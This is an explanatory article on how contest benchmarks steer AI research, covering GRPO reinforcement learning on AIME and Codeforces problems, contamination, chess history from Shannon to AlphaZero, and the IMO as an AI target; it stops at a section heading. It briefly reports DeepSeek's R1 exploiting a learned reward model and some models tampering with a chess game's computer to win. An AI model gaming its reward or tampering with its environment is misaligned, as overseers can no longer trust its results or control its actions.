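# How contest-style benchmarks steer which capabilities AI laboratories chase and which they neglect

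## What a contest-style benchmark is and how it becomes a training target

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A contest-style benchmark is taken from a human competition or modeled on one. It has short, self-contained problems, a time limit, a clear score, and a ranking of people to compare the machine's result with. Chess was used this way for decades, and olympiad mathematics and competitive programming have since replaced it. AI companies now report contest scores when they release a model, and they train models on thousands of old contest problems.

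Researchers disagree about how contest-style benchmarks affect the field. Some think progress on contests also brings progress in general ability. Others think contests distort research by drawing effort toward whatever is easy to score. Still others think contests change fairly little, since companies would pursue skills they can check and sell anyway. To judge between these views, it helps to know how the contests work and what happens in a training run that uses them.

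### The contests

Most of the argument concerns five competitions, two in mathematics and three in programming. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as a step toward choosing the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO began in 1959 and draws more than 600 school students from over 110 countries. The programming contests are Codeforces, a website that holds rated rounds all year; the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students; and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for universities.

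| Contest | Who competes | Format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | High-school students who did well in an earlier round | 15 questions, 3 hours | Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999; one point if right, no penalty if wrong |
| IMO | National teams of up to six, each student working alone | 6 problems over two days, 4.5 hours a day | Human markers give each written proof 0 to 7 points; maximum 42 |
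| Codeforces | Anyone, online | Several problems, usually two to three hours | Hidden tests judge the programs; each round moves a contestant's rating up or down, much as in chess |
| IOI | National teams of up to four, each student working alone | 6 problems over two days, 5 hours a day | Hidden tests give up to 100 points a problem, with partial credit; maximum 600 |
| ICPC World Finals | University teams of three sharing one computer | Ten or more problems, 5 hours | Hidden tests accept or reject each program; most problems solved wins, and time breaks ties |

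In each of these contests, someone other than the contestant chooses the problems beforehand. Each problem has a solution that its setters know, and the problem statement gives all the information a contestant needs. The IMO's *Regulations* also call for new problems that no other competition has used, so that nobody can win by having seen the answer.

The five contests are marked differently, and for AI this matters more than whether a contest tests mathematics or programming. Marking an AIME paper means comparing fifteen numbers with a list of correct answers. Under ICPC rules, a submitted program is either accepted or rejected with a label such as "wrong answer" or "time-limit exceeded". IMO proofs need human markers. The team's leaders and a separate group of coordinators each assess a proof against a marking scheme that the jury approved beforehand, then meet to agree on the score.

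In the ICPC, which describes its problems as "real-world" ones, a team is finished with a program once it passes the tests, and nobody has to read, extend or repair it later. A working programmer, by contrast, often starts from a vague request and a large body of other people's code. A research mathematician has to pick a question without knowing whether anyone can answer it, and sometimes the choice of question is most of the achievement. The table contains no open-ended tasks like these, which have no agreed answer key and in which part of the job is choosing the question or judging quality.

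### From contest problem to training signal

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns by predicting enormous amounts of existing text. Companies then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters can provide the score, but they are slow and their tastes vary. A contest problem usually comes with a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program can compute by checking the answer.

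The Chinese company DeepSeek described the whole procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper about its model R1. Others took it up quickly. The AI researcher Huan Sun remarked in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models might owe something to R1. The loop goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several separate answers. DeepSeek drew 16 answers per problem and took 32 problems at a time.
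2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final number or expression with the reference answer. In programming it runs the submitted code against hidden tests. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The software compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. The changed model then moves on to new problems.

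The third step is what makes the training "group-relative". *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, introduced the method under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older methods trained a second large model to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO drops that model and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

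Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. Each right answer lies 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Square those distances and average them over the eight answers, and the result is 0.1875; its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. A wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. (This divides by 8 when averaging, as the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, does. Dividing by 7, another common convention, gives a standard deviation of 0.46 and slightly smaller advantages.)

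The advantages depend on the difficulty of the problem. If only 1 answer in 8 is right, it gets +2.65, so a rare success counts for a lot. If 7 in 8 are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong answer gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The useful problems are those that the model solves some of the time. Contest problems appeal to laboratories in large part because they are already sorted by difficulty. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions, for example, ranged from regional contests to international olympiads.

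Nothing else about the answer affects the calculation. A correct final number gets +1.73 whether the argument behind it is muddled or elegant. A solution with a single slip in the last line gets −0.58, the same as nonsense. An honest "I don't know" also gets −0.58, so a wrong guess is penalized no more than admitting ignorance. In the basic version of *DeepSeekMath*'s method, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the wrong turns in a successful answer are reinforced as much as the steps that solved the problem.

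DeepSeek's actual procedure also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. If all eight answers do this, each gets the same bonus, and subtracting the mean cancels it. Two further terms, which don't depend on the quality of the mathematics, limit how far one update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference copy.

Training can also change behavior that the reward doesn't cover. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, on these rewards alone, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning, presumably because checking its work helped it reach right answers, though checking itself was not rewarded. It also began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which nothing in the reward discouraged.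 For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability the loop creates. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after reinforcement learning by drawing many answers to each question. Training raised the share of questions on which the most common answer was right, but not the share on which at least one answer was right. This suggests that training made the model better at settling on solutions it could already reach. However, the comparison was made in 2024 with a small model and two mathematics benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this view.

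The method has also spread beyond contests to document processing. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that verifiable rewards reflect "genuine task quality", while a learned judge offers only a proxy. That seems partly right, because a model can't flatter a fixed check the way it can flatter a judge. But matching numbers and passed tests are still proxies for good mathematics and good software.

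The need to check each answer quickly and reliably also limits which contests labs can train on. AIME answers are easy to check, and so are programs with hidden tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness is hard to determine, which ruled out the format the IMO uses. It also wrote that it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long.

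### One contest, three uses

A company can use the same competition for measurement, training and publicity, as DeepSeek did with R1. It measured the model on the 2024 AIME and on Codeforces problems. It had also gathered 5,151 Codeforces problems for training, along with 2,504 from AtCoder, a similar Japanese site. These sites don't publish their hidden tests, so DeepSeek had another of its models write new ones, then filtered them using people's past correct and incorrect submissions. DeepSeek also reported that R1 outperforms 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces, a result that works as publicity because people can understand it without technical knowledge.

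Measurement needs problems the model has never seen, while training needs many old problems with answers. Publicity needs a contest that outsiders respect, with human competitors to beat. A prestige target is a result that a laboratory seeks partly for publicity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, reports that benchmarks are central to how companies release and market AI tools.

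R1's 96.3% in the comparison with human competitors comes from an estimated rating, not from live rounds. DeepSeek ran the model on problems from ten contests in Codeforces' second division, which is below the top one, using expert-written tests, and calculated the rating it would be expected to earn. For the AIME, the paper's human baseline is the average contestant. These contestants are strong high-school students, since the MAA invites roughly the top few per cent from the qualifying exams.

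### What can go wrong with a score

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Professional exams are the standard example. A language model may pass the bar exam, but two critics quoted by Eriksson and colleagues point out that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day".

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and ask what else must be true before its score supports a wider claim. If a model gets 80% on one year's AIME, concluding that it would get about 80% on fresh AIME questions requires assuming that the test questions played no part in building it, and that they are a fair and large enough sample. The two AIME papers set each year have only 30 questions in total, so the last assumption is doubtful. Concluding that the model would do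 well in other competitions requires evidence from other competitions. Claiming that it is good at mathematics requires an argument that contest problems capture what matters in mathematics, which no number of contest scores can provide.

This tends to affect rankings less than raw scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that other researchers rebuilt with new pictures, following the original method. Existing models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new set, but their order stayed the same. If the same holds for contests, it is safer to read a score as "this model beats that one" than as "this model can solve 80% of such problems".

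A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits once used to test new techniques, saturated long ago, and current methods get about 99.87% right. When a contest problem stops being useful for measurement, it also stops being useful for training at about the same time, because the advantages in the arithmetic above are all zero once a model gets every sampled answer right. The company then needs harder problems.

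Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on Codeforces problems. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised the older problems.

Companies try to filter such material out, with partial success. DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a ten-token sequence with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. Students took the 2024 AIME early that year, and R1's underlying model was trained on data up to July, so R1's headline AIME score is reliable only if the filter worked.

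Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *DeepSeek-R1* describes an example. For requests with no answer to check, such as creative writing, DeepSeek trained a separate model to score helpfulness and used its scores as the reward. As training went on, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because R1 was learning to exploit the scoring model. To limit this, DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

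## How chess became AI's standard test and what that did to research

AI researchers spent decades trying to build a machine that could beat the world chess champion. They succeeded in 1997, but one of the field's founders complained that they had learned too little in the process. Computer chess therefore provides early evidence on whether contests help or distort research.

### From Shannon to Deep Blue

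In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the first published article on the subject, the mathematician Claude Shannon admitted that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance". He hoped that solving it would lead to solutions for more significant problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and making logical deductions. Chess seemed a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact, a computer can represent the board easily, and the game is neither trivial nor impossibly hard. People also believed that playing chess well required thought. Shannon wrote that a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

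Shannon treated chess as a model organism, a simple, convenient system that researchers study in the hope of learning something general. The comparison with biology came from Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. When physicists complained that he was using scarce computer time for a chess match, he answered that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists have long used *Drosophila*, a fruit fly, to study heredity because a generation takes only two weeks and a thousand flies fit in a bottle.

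John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, often repeated the remark. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), he credited it to Kronrod "to the best of my recollection" and thought Kronrod had probably said it in 1966. McCarthy later gave the year as 1965, as does the historian Nathan Ensmenger. Programs from the two men's institutions also played a four-game match in 1967, which the Soviet program won 3–1 after nine months, according to the Computer History Museum's catalog entry for the photograph *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090*.

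In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and AI researcher, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. MacHack Six, a program from MIT, became the first to beat a person in official tournament play in 1967. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. On 11 May 1997 its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and examined 200 million positions a second, and IBM took it apart soon after the match.

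### Why chess beat the alternatives

Most of Shannon's reasons for studying chess would also have justified studying checkers or Go. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) therefore looks to the customs and institutions people had built around chess to explain why it became AI's standard test.

Prestige was one reason chess became AI's standard test. Europeans and Americans had long regarded chess as the height of intellectual achievement, while few people outside Asia played Go. Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Another reason was that many early programmers played chess. Shannon and Alan Turing were keen amateurs, and IBM's early programmers included a US Open chess champion. Computer firms advertised for chess players, much as AI companies now employ olympiad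 medallists.

Chess was convenient, too. Players recorded games in a standard notation, so researchers had a large stock of games, openings and puzzles that they could easily feed to a computer. After changing a program, they could test it on positions that experts had already analyzed. Players were also used to opponents they couldn't see, because many played by mail. And chess had numerical ratings, first the Harkness system and then the Elo system, which put people and programs on a single scale. Researchers working on language or deductive reasoning had no comparable measure of their progress.

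Chess contests publicized that progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs in a 1965 attack on AI, so researchers arranged a game between him and MacHack. He lost, and they publicized the result, although Dreyfus had never claimed to play well and his argument didn't depend on his skill. The Cold War added drama to matches between American and Soviet programs. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, by any method. The publicity helped a field that had promised a great deal, particularly after a critical report by the British mathematician James Lighthill led to cuts in AI funding.

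Chess had become both a contest-style benchmark and a source of prestige. Looking back in 1997, McCarthy suspected that big companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A perfect program would follow every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 such lines. A computer checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

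A practical program looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. Shannon's formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It subtracted Black's total from White's, so a positive score favored White.

The minimax method turns these estimates into a choice of move. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions:

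| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −3 | +9 | −3 |

Black will choose whichever reply gives the lower score, so move A is worth +1 and move B is worth −3, and White should play A. The +9 doesn't matter, because Black would never allow it. In a deeper tree, the program works backward from the final positions in the same way, taking the lowest value wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

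The number of positions grows very quickly as a chess program looks further ahead. If each position has 38 legal moves, looking ahead one move by each side produces 38 × 38 = 1,444 positions. Looking ahead two moves by each side produces 38^4, or about 2.1 million.

Alpha–beta pruning reaches the same decision with less work. Suppose the program has found that move A is worth +1 and then finds that one of Black's replies to B leads to a position worth −3. B can't be worth more than −3, whatever Black's other reply leads to, so the program skips that reply and scores three positions instead of four. The saving is greatest when the program examines the best moves first. Then four half-moves require 2 × 38^2 − 1 = 2,887 evaluations. With the 2.1 million evaluations that a full search needs for four half-moves, a well-ordered alpha–beta search can look about seven half-moves ahead. Several people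 had the idea independently. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists McCarthy, Arthur Samuel, Alexander Brudno, and Simon with his collaborator Allen Newell.

Shannon's paper came before alpha–beta, and he considered two other ways to limit the computation. A Type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. He worked out this design in detail but expected it to be "both slow and a weak player". Looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at one microsecond each. The search might also stop at a misleading point, such as after White takes a queen but before Black takes one back.

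A Type B program searches selectively, following captures and checks until the position settles and dropping unpromising moves early. Strong players do something similar. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

Shannon's reasons for preferring Type B were more practical than the resemblance to human thought that Ensmenger cites. He wanted to save computing time, and he warned against designing a strategy "in our own image", since computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognizing patterns. He thought they should calculate more than people do, with some selection to limit the work.

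### Why Type B lost

Shannon had also noticed the danger that a selective search may discard "moves which merely look bad at first sight", and early Type B programs did this. In chess, overlooking a single reply can lose the game, whereas examining a thousand useless moves takes only time, and each new computer reduced that time.

According to an essay by the Computer History Museum, alpha–beta could cut the effective number of choices per position from 38 to about 6, which fits the best-case formula (the square root of 38 is 6.2). Each extra half-move then multiplies the work by about six, so a computer six times as fast can look one half-move further without the programmer knowing anything new about chess. Programs that looked six to eight moves ahead easily beat those that looked only four.

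Type A programs were also easy to write and hard to break. Microchess, a 1976 program, fit into about a kilobyte of memory. A programmer could revise the scoring formula without changing the search, then enter the next tournament to see whether the revision helped. Ensmenger points out that all this let computer chess improve visibly every year, which was rare in AI at the time.

Accounts differ slightly on when the changeover happened. McCarthy dated the end of early pruning to about 1969, while the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* says Type B remained the most popular approach until the 1970s. Ensmenger says programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0, a minimax program with alpha–beta, won the first US computer championships in the early 1970s. By the 1980s the leading teams were building special chess hardware. The Computer History Museum describes chess by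 then as "a computer design problem, not an AI problem", and says Deep Blue's software techniques were mostly twenty years old.

### Racing fruit flies

Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess shaped AI research much as the choice of the fruit fly shaped genetics. The fly bred quickly and adapted well to laboratory life. It suited the study of how traits pass from parents to offspring, and geneticists used it to map where genes lie on chromosomes. Embryology, the study of how an egg develops into an animal, received much less attention.

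In this comparison, deep search did for computer chess what chromosome mapping did for genetics. It produced steady results, and researchers neglected methods closer to human planning. In 1958 Newell and Simon insisted that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, as a way of studying human thought. Teams that wanted to win tournaments soon abandoned that goal.

When chromosome mapping became routine, geneticists began studying wild flies, both in the laboratory and in nature, and *Drosophila* became useful again, this time for research on populations. Ensmenger wrote that computer chess "had no such second act".

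McCarthy (1997) had made much the same complaint in *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory. He compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

He listed three things people do that chess programs had dropped or never learned:

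- People consider only the promising moves. Programmers gave this up when they stopped pruning early.
- People carry a lesson from one line of play to another. An early Soviet program did this too: if a move had failed in one position, it rejected similar moves in parallel positions unless something relevant had changed. Later programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
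- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyze them somewhat separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. People would play almost as well as before, he thought, while programs of the time would be unable to look far ahead.

In a 1974 thesis, the chess programmer Hans Berliner used an endgame position to argue that programs needed an overall plan. A person sees that White's king can walk around the blocked pawns and capture one from behind, and that most of Black's moves in the meantime make no difference. In 1989 John McCarthy informally asked entrants in the World Computer Chess Championship to try the position. Every program solved it in three to twenty seconds by searching through the moves. Counting correct answers would not have revealed that none of the programs had formed the plan the position was supposed to require.

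The goal of chess is to win, and Deep Blue did, so it wasn't exploiting a flawed scoring rule. But chess lacked construct validity as a test of general intelligence. People had taken it to be one because the humans who were good at it seemed intelligent, and a machine could get the same results another way. In 1996, during an earlier match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had once thought that chess required thought and now realized that it didn't, a reaction Shannon had foreseen in 1950.

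### How far the damage went

There is strong evidence that tournaments narrowed computer chess itself, and some of it comes from inside the field. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Thought and Deep Blue, co-wrote *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), which defended chess as a test bed but conceded that computer chess researchers had focused "on performance above all else". The paper summed up a common attitude as "brute force works, why study anything else?"

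In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) blamed the incentives in computer chess more than the game itself. He observed that the people working on chess programs mostly wanted to win tournaments or sell chess machines, and both aims gave them reasons to keep their methods secret. He proposed competitions that would reward programs for solving a position while examining as few possibilities as possible. In 1997 he suggested a tournament with one second per move on identical computers, so that teams could gain only by having better ideas.

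Ensmenger's larger claim, that chess and deep search came to dominate AI research and overshadowed other problems and methods, is harder to accept. Levinson and colleagues complained that the rest of the AI community did not appreciate computer chess. In the 1980s much of that community was working on expert systems, programs that apply large collections of rules written down by human specialists, and the Computer History Museum says chess had become largely irrelevant to AI by the time Kasparov lost. Chess research was not easy to fund, either. McCarthy once persuaded a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's thesis on chess tactics was worthwhile science, but the manager asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support". Chess remained the public symbol of AI after it had lost its influence over what most AI researchers did.

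It's also unclear what researchers would have achieved with a different game. Ensmenger suggests that Go might have sent AI in another direction, but the methods that eventually worked in Go relied on neural networks, which researchers long considered too slow and inaccurate for games. If researchers had chosen Go in 1960, they might have spent several decades building weak programs.

### What computer chess contributed

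Competition between chess programs still produced some useful science. Chess programmers developed iterative deepening, in which a program searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and uses each pass to decide which moves to examine first in the next. That ordering brings alpha–beta search closer to its best case. They also had their programs store analyzed positions to avoid repeating the work when a different sequence of moves led to the same position. Programmers shared these techniques freely at tournaments, which somewhat weakens McCarthy's complaint about secrecy.

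Search is now a basic tool of computing, but only part of that is due to chess research. The A* method, which navigation apps use to find routes, came from work on a robot called Shakey. Chess hardware showed what many specialized processors could do in parallel, but its chips generated moves and scored positions for chess, so the designs had few other uses.

Psychologists got more from chess than AI researchers did. In *Skill in Chess* (1988, first published in 1973), Simon and Chase wrote that chess had proved "an excellent model environment" for studying how people solve problems. Ensmenger cites the article as the first printed comparison between chess and *Drosophila* in AI, but Simon and Chase open it by arguing that psychology needs a *Drosophila*. Psychologists wanted to know how people chose their moves, so a program that won by choosing moves differently couldn't settle their question.

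The most important early result came from checkers. Shannon had suggested that a program might adjust its own scoring formula according to the games it won and lost, but he thought the methods available in 1950 impractical. Arthur Samuel of IBM made the idea work. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he described giving a program the rules and a list of features that might matter, without specifying how much each counted or whether it was good or bad. The program tuned its formula by playing against a copy of itself, and after 8 to 10 hours of play it played better than Samuel.

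A publicized win can end a line of research too early, as happened with checkers. Samuel's program beat a strong player, Robert Nealey, in a single game. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people wrongly concluded that checkers was solved, and researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for over 25 years. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported in 1967 that an improved version of the program still couldn't beat the masters. Most researchers left a game in which a program could learn and still had plenty of room to improve, and took up a more prestigious one in which faster hardware was enough to improve play.

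### Was AlphaZero the second act?

After Deep Blue, researchers who worked on games turned to Go. A Go player can have as many as 361 possible moves, so checking every line of play more than a few turns ahead is impractical. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes two breaks with the chess tradition. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some lines of play instead of checking them all. In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. AlphaGo, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, combined the two approaches. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1, a result experts had thought was at least ten years away.

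DeepMind then took the method back to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. It used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each.

At the start of training the network's choices are random. For any position it produces a probability for each move (p) and a forecast of the result (v), where a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A tree search then tries out continuations, favoring moves that look promising or that it has rarely explored. The number of times the search visits each move gives a new, usually better set of probabilities (π), and the program uses these to choose its move. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to make this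 quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p

The squared term penalizes bad forecasts. If the network predicted +0.2 and the game ended in a win, scored as 1, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Another term pulls the network's initial probability for each move toward the probability the search reaches after looking ahead. A small third term discourages very large weights in the network. The improved network then guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

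AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match at one minute a move, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero was a Type B program that had learned for itself which moves to ignore, and it examined 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues called this selective search arguably more "human-like" and traced the idea to Shannon.

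AlphaZero answered much of McCarthy's complaint. In 1989 he had predicted that radically new ideas would make search thousands or even millions of times more efficient, and AlphaZero searched almost 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish. He was wrong about one detail, because AlphaZero has no explicit step for dividing the Go board into separate groups of stones, which he thought a strong program would need. AlphaZero also fell short of his hope for champions that used far less computing. Each position took much more computation to evaluate, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate the training games.

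Ensmenger wrote six years before AlphaZero, so his account could not cover it. Whether AlphaZero made chess useful to research again depends on what one expects from a model organism. If a model organism has to yield fundamental theory, AlphaZero probably doesn't qualify. Plaat describes the main advances in game-playing as driven by experiment and engineering, with many theoretical questions still open. If the aim is a method that works beyond the game it was developed for, AlphaZero qualifies, at least across three board games. But DeepMind devised the method for Go and used chess to check whether it was general. Chess was a good check because decades of competition had produced such strong opponents.

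Like DeepSeek's R1, AlphaZero learned from a verifiable reward, which was the result of each game. Chess suits this method unusually well because a program can generate an unlimited number of new games by playing itself, and its opponent improves as it does. A collection of old olympiad problems doesn't supply new problems or get harder as the program improves.

### Chess as a test for language models

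Researchers use chess to test whether a general-purpose language model can keep track of a position, obey the rules and plan ahead without special chess training. Nobody needs such a model to play well, because specialized programs have been far stronger than any person for years. Researchers usually describe the position in text, ask for a move, and record illegal moves and results against other models or ordinary chess programs. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, held a knockout tournament between general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Chess can also test conduct, since some models with access to the computer running the game have tampered with it to win.

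## How olympiad mathematics became a target for AI companies

By 2025 a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had much the same standing in AI as the world chess title had in the 1990s. Academics who work on proof-checking software, not AI companies, first proposed this target in 2019. Other outsiders added a set of easier problems, a public bet and a $10 million prize before any company came close to a medal.

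### Outsiders set the target

The IMO Grand Challenge began in 2019 with Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research and a small group that included Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The group wanted someone to build an AI system that could win an IMO gold medal, and chose the IMO partly for its fame.

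The rules were also meant to produce a result that nobody could dispute. The system would receive and answer the problems in Lean, with no partial credit. It would have the same 4.5 hours as the students for each set of three problems, and could use any amount of computing power. Its builders would have to publish it before the first day of the contest.

In 2019, AI was so far from this goal that the challenge couldn't measure small improvements. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced an easier benchmark. The team, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, including the AIME, and sorted them into five levels of difficulty. They chose contest problems over textbook exercises because a standard formula usually isn't enough to solve a contest problem.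 Each problem had one final answer that a program could check. The best language model got 6.9% right. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 90%.

Scores on MATH rose much faster than forecasters expected. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's creators, predicted a top score of 12.7% by June 2022. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% that month. Sébastien Bubeck, now at OpenAI, recalls in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that Minerva impressed him at the time because it could draw a line through points on a coordinate system. In 2023 OpenAI researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training set and kept the other 500 for testing. Many later papers report scores only on those 500.

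The IMO also became a test of theories about AI progress. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI's abilities to grow fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, expected sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ, and chose whether an AI would be able to win IMO gold by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. On those numbers, a gold medal should double an observer's odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster, while the absence of one would favor Christiano only slightly, by 92 to 84. Yudkowsky forecast only whether the ability would exist, because he thought the Grand Challenge's requirement that the system be public could prevent a win even if it did.

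In November 2023, XTX Markets, a London trading firm, announced the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, or AIMO Prize. Half the money was for the first publicly shared model to reach gold-medal standard in a competition the organizers approved, and the rest was for progress toward that goal. XTX wanted to encourage open development because the strongest models were by then mostly secret.

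Although the prize was for writing olympiad proofs, its progress rounds ran on Kaggle and used problems with whole-number answers, like those in the AIME, because a program could mark them. In NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, members of a winning team describe submitting a model each evening and waiting five hours to see how it did on 50 problems. The team was spread across the US, Armenia, Finland, Germany and Northern Ireland, and changed the model in shifts.

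### DeepMind's silver in 2024

Google DeepMind was the first company to come close to a gold medal. In July 2024 two of its systems solved four of that year's six IMO problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems.

AlphaProof applied the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, to proofs in Lean. It worked roughly like this:

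1. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million statements in Lean. Many translations were inaccurate, but an inaccurate translation can still be a usable exercise.
2. AlphaProof looked at what it had to prove and proposed a next step. Lean either rejected the step or returned what remained to be proved.
3. A tree search explored the promising continuations, as in chess.
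4. When Lean accepted a complete proof or disproof, training made the steps that led to it more likely.
5. For a hard contest problem, the system generated many variations on it and trained on those before returning to the original.

Proofs written in Lean have a verifiable reward that proofs in ordinary language lack, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean.

In 2024, DeepMind staff translated the IMO problems into formal mathematical language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), while students get nine hours for the whole contest. Two mathematicians marked the proofs under IMO rules. Timothy Gowers has won an IMO gold medal and a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Joseph Myers chaired the committee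 that selected that year's problems. The systems' 28 points therefore show that the proofs were good, but they aren't comparable to a student's 28 points because the systems had human help and more time.

### The AIME and reasoning models

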